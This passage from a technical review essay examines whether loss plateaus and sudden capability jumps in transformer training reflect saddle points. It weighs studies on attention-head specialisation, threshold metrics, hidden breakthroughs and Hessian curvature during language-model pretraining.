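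Varre and colleagues then trained the simplified transformer on trigram data with five distinct tokens and sequences of 32 tokens. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Later, on a plateau, both attended to the previous token, which made the model a bigram estimator. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again. In a run on data with a context of three tokens, the loss plateaued at the levels of the corresponding shorter-context estimators.

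This is the closest match between theory and observation for any transformer, but the theorem leaves three gaps. Each token appears only about six times in a sequence of 32, far from the infinite limit. The theorem does not give the curvature at the points, so it does not establish that they are saddles. Because the gradient vanishes only as the weights grow without bound, there may be no exact critical point at any finite weights.

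Varre and colleagues also leave open how a network escapes. They write that it eventually does so "due to landscape curvature or stochastic noise", the two explanations that the noise experiments tried to separate. The theorem does not cover a weight penalty, which would keep the weights finite, so it makes no prediction about transitions in β.

On the loss plateau, both attention heads copy the same token. This state looks much like the critical points that arise from duplicating a hidden unit, and the model leaves it only when the heads begin to differ.

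### What changes while the loss stands still

The weights can keep changing while the loss curve is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one head to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. Every training step used new examples, so the network had nothing to memorise and the plateau cannot be grokking.

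Early in the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number, but it mostly repeated itself for the rest of its output. Within about 50 steps, about 80 per cent of neighbouring outputs were identical, and the internal representations of different positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present before training.

In the correct solution, each output needs to attend only to the two numbers it adds. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on these positions rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8. Much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed. Similarly, in the A and B example, a and b grow a hundredfold before the loss changes noticeably. Such hidden progress is therefore expected near a saddle, although it can also occur on other kinds of plateau.

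Gopalani and Hu also multiplied attention to the correct positions by a constant from the start of training. A factor of 10 made the network learn faster and reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6, while factors of 0.2 and 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of a trained one and trained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared. Neither the trained embeddings without the attention weights nor the trained feed-forward layer helped. Slow learning of attention was therefore a cause of the delay in this task.

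Researchers have tried a similar intervention on induction heads, the circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Olsson and colleagues saw this circuit form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, together with a sharp improvement in the use of context. They then changed the architecture to give each position direct access to information about the previous token. This change allowed one-layer models to gain the ability, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models to gain it earlier.

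The saddle account can explain this result. The circuit normally needs one head to copy the previous token and another to use the copy, and these correspond to a and b in the example. If the architecture supplies a, then b has a gradient from the start and there is no saddle to escape. But the result would also follow from any account in which two parts take longer to learn than one. These interventions identify which part of the network limits the pace of learning, but they do not distinguish a saddle from a long, gentle slope in the same weights.

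Gopalani and Hu are sceptical of saddle-to-saddle proofs for transformers because these proofs assume vanishingly small starting weights and diagonal attention matrices, which keep the components of a token's representation from mixing. The objection is fair, and their own transformers plateaued even though neither assumption held. Other work partly addresses it. Zhang and colleagues analysed linear self-attention without requiring diagonal matrices, though they still assumed small starting weights. Varre and colleagues need no assumption about the starting weights because they do not follow the path of training.

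Gopalani and Hu examined early checkpoints (saved copies) of four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, to see whether the internal patterns occur in real language models. The similarity between representations started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) also used Pythia checkpoints and describes training as leaving a "drifting phase". In the extreme form of this phase, all tokens have merged into one cluster.

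These measurements show that large models go through a similar internal state, but not that this state delays their training. Neither the similarity of representations nor the phase diagram measures the slope of the loss. The Pythia release also has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a sudden change in that interval would look the same as a gradual one.

### All-or-nothing scores

Some sudden improvements come from the way researchers score a model. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.7, it gets about 3 per cent of whole answers right. At 0.9 the figure is 35 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 90 per cent. If researchers count only complete answers, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, although the model has improved steadily.

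Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the sudden gains in ability reported as language models get larger may come from how ability is measured. When they replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states as a theorem that a score with a threshold can jump even if the quantity behind it changes by arbitrarily small steps.

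The best-known reply comes from Du and colleagues. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that performance on certain tasks rises sharply once a model's pretraining loss falls below a particular value, whether or not the metric is continuous. This suggests that some jumps are real but gives little support to the saddle account, because the pretraining loss can fall past that value without slowing down.

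The objection was about model size, but it applies equally to training time. It does not undermine the n-gram plateaus or the transformer that Sahasrabudhe stalled at a loss of log K, because cross-entropy is a continuous measure. It is a serious problem for claims based on accuracy alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking such claims by replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones, varying the prompts and task difficulty, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

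### A transition in a small character model

Hong and Hong tried to answer this objection by using continuous measures. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, repeated the run with five random seeds, and analysed text that the model generated at different points in training. They counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

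They looked for a point at which several measures changed together, and found one between epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The training and validation losses showed nothing unusual. (The paper gives the position of the transition in both epochs and steps. Steps are more plausible, since a model that had read the whole text 230 times would hardly still be producing fragments.)

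Hong and Hong's main measure is the index of dispersion. They split the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by the mean. They expected a value of 1 for events that occur independently and at random, as in a Poisson distribution. During training, the index for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while the index for incorrect words rose towards 1. They interpret this as a change from random to orderly use of words.

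A rising share of correct words is a simpler explanation for the swap. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21 and have the same variance. If each word is correct independently with probability p, the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, without any change in how orderly the text is. The other statistical measure, the divergence from a Poisson distribution, would also depend only on p in this case. The measures agree partly because they all depend on the share of correct words.

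That share might still have changed abruptly, but this is hard to judge because Hong and Hong mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next character. If the probability of a character rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and that of its only alternative falls by the same amount, the output switches from one to the other. Greedy decoding thus brings back the threshold that the continuous measures were meant to avoid. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to whole words would remove it.

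Hong and Hong also take the temporary rise in incorrect words as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier. Crossing a barrier would require the loss to rise first, but their loss curves are smooth. If the change in vocabulary reflects the landscape, descent past a saddle fits these curves better than crossing a barrier, but an ordinary slope fits them as well as a saddle does.

### Many small steps in a smooth curve

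The smooth loss curve of a language model could hide many small transitions, as a linear network with one hidden layer illustrates. Suppose that its features have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The network learns each feature after a time roughly inversely proportional to the feature's strength, and learning it lowers the error by an amount proportional to the strength squared. Once the network has learned the first k features, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the error falls approximately as one over the training time. The hundredth feature removes only about 1 per cent of the remaining error, and its drop overlaps with many others, so nobody could pick out the individual saddles from the loss curve.

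*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a version of BERT whose training discouraged attention between grammatically related words. The model's validation loss fell smoothly, but its ability to use context improved in separate steps, first for the longest contexts and then for shorter ones. The short-to-long order in the n-gram experiments is therefore not universal.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding such steps. The method tracks each example's loss and divides each change in that loss among a set of directions in weight space. To a first approximation, a direction's share is the slope of the example's loss along that direction multiplied by how far the weights moved along it. The method then groups examples whose losses fall at the same time along the same direction.

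The first test of the method used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that require carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent when the loss was divided by direction. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions analysed had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma.

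These results are good evidence that a single loss curve can hide separate skills, but weaker evidence that each skill arrived suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a smooth curve has such a moment. They call a breakthrough hidden if that moment comes after the total loss has levelled off, regardless of how sharp the change is. They also discard examples whose loss rises along a given direction, which removed almost half of the examples on average in the addition task.

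Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the loss curves upward most strongly, so their analysis leaves out the downward-curving directions along which a network escapes a strict saddle. The method works with any set of directions and could include these.

### Curvature during pretraining

Several groups have recently measured the Hessian in much larger models. The most relevant study for saddles is *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* by Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained more than 100 language models with 43 to 787 million weights and estimated the smallest eigenvalue as well as the largest at over 3,000 checkpoints.

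Estimating the smallest eigenvalue from a single batch exaggerates negative curvature. Suppose one batch gives curvatures of 1 and −1 in two directions and another gives −1 and 1. Each batch has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, yet the average of the two surfaces is flat. Cai and colleagues avoided this bias by drawing new batches throughout the calculation. They also rescaled the curvature to account for AdamW's different step sizes for different weights.

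They found negative curvature throughout pretraining. After the first few per cent of each run, it was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. They call this ratio "saddleness", but it does not measure how close a network is to a saddle point, because the gradient must also be zero there.

The result complicates the search for saddles in language models. In Sahasrabudhe's small transformer, the smallest eigenvalue was negative on the plateau and positive after the drop, so its sign seemed to mark the transition. In language-model pretraining, it stays negative while the loss falls steadily. Cai and colleagues also compared real training with training on a quadratic approximation of the loss around each checkpoint. Under the approximation, the weights diverged along the directions of negative curvature, while the real network remained stable. A network can therefore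 have negative curvature throughout training without a sudden drop in loss, and the simple picture of sliding off a saddle does not describe this behavior.

Measurements on still larger models are less informative. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports large negative eigenvalues for a finished OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, but calls the result "only indicative". The measurement used a small set of Wikipedia text, and the model's exact training data is not known outside OpenAI, so the error surface measured is not the one the model trained on. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion weights during training, but its measure tracks the strongest upward curvature and would not detect a saddle.

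Nearly all of this work examines finished training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the same of research on internal warning signs, which researchers usually identify in the trained model and then trace back through its checkpoints. It also notes that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads has not been fully established in realistic transformers. Researchers can use checkpoints to see when an ability appeared, what came before it and which parts of the network changed. To find the cause of a delay, they need to change the network's position in the error landscape during the plateau and measure how long it then takes to leave.

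In the A and B example, reducing a and b tenfold during the plateau would lengthen it by about 14 units of time. Each further tenfold reduction would add another 14, without limit, because the network would be getting closer to an exact saddle. On an ordinary slope, moving a network back along its path would delay it by no more than the time it took to reach its current point. In a small transformer, an experimenter could find the direction in which the network leaves its plateau, move copies of the network back along that direction by different amounts, and compare the delays.
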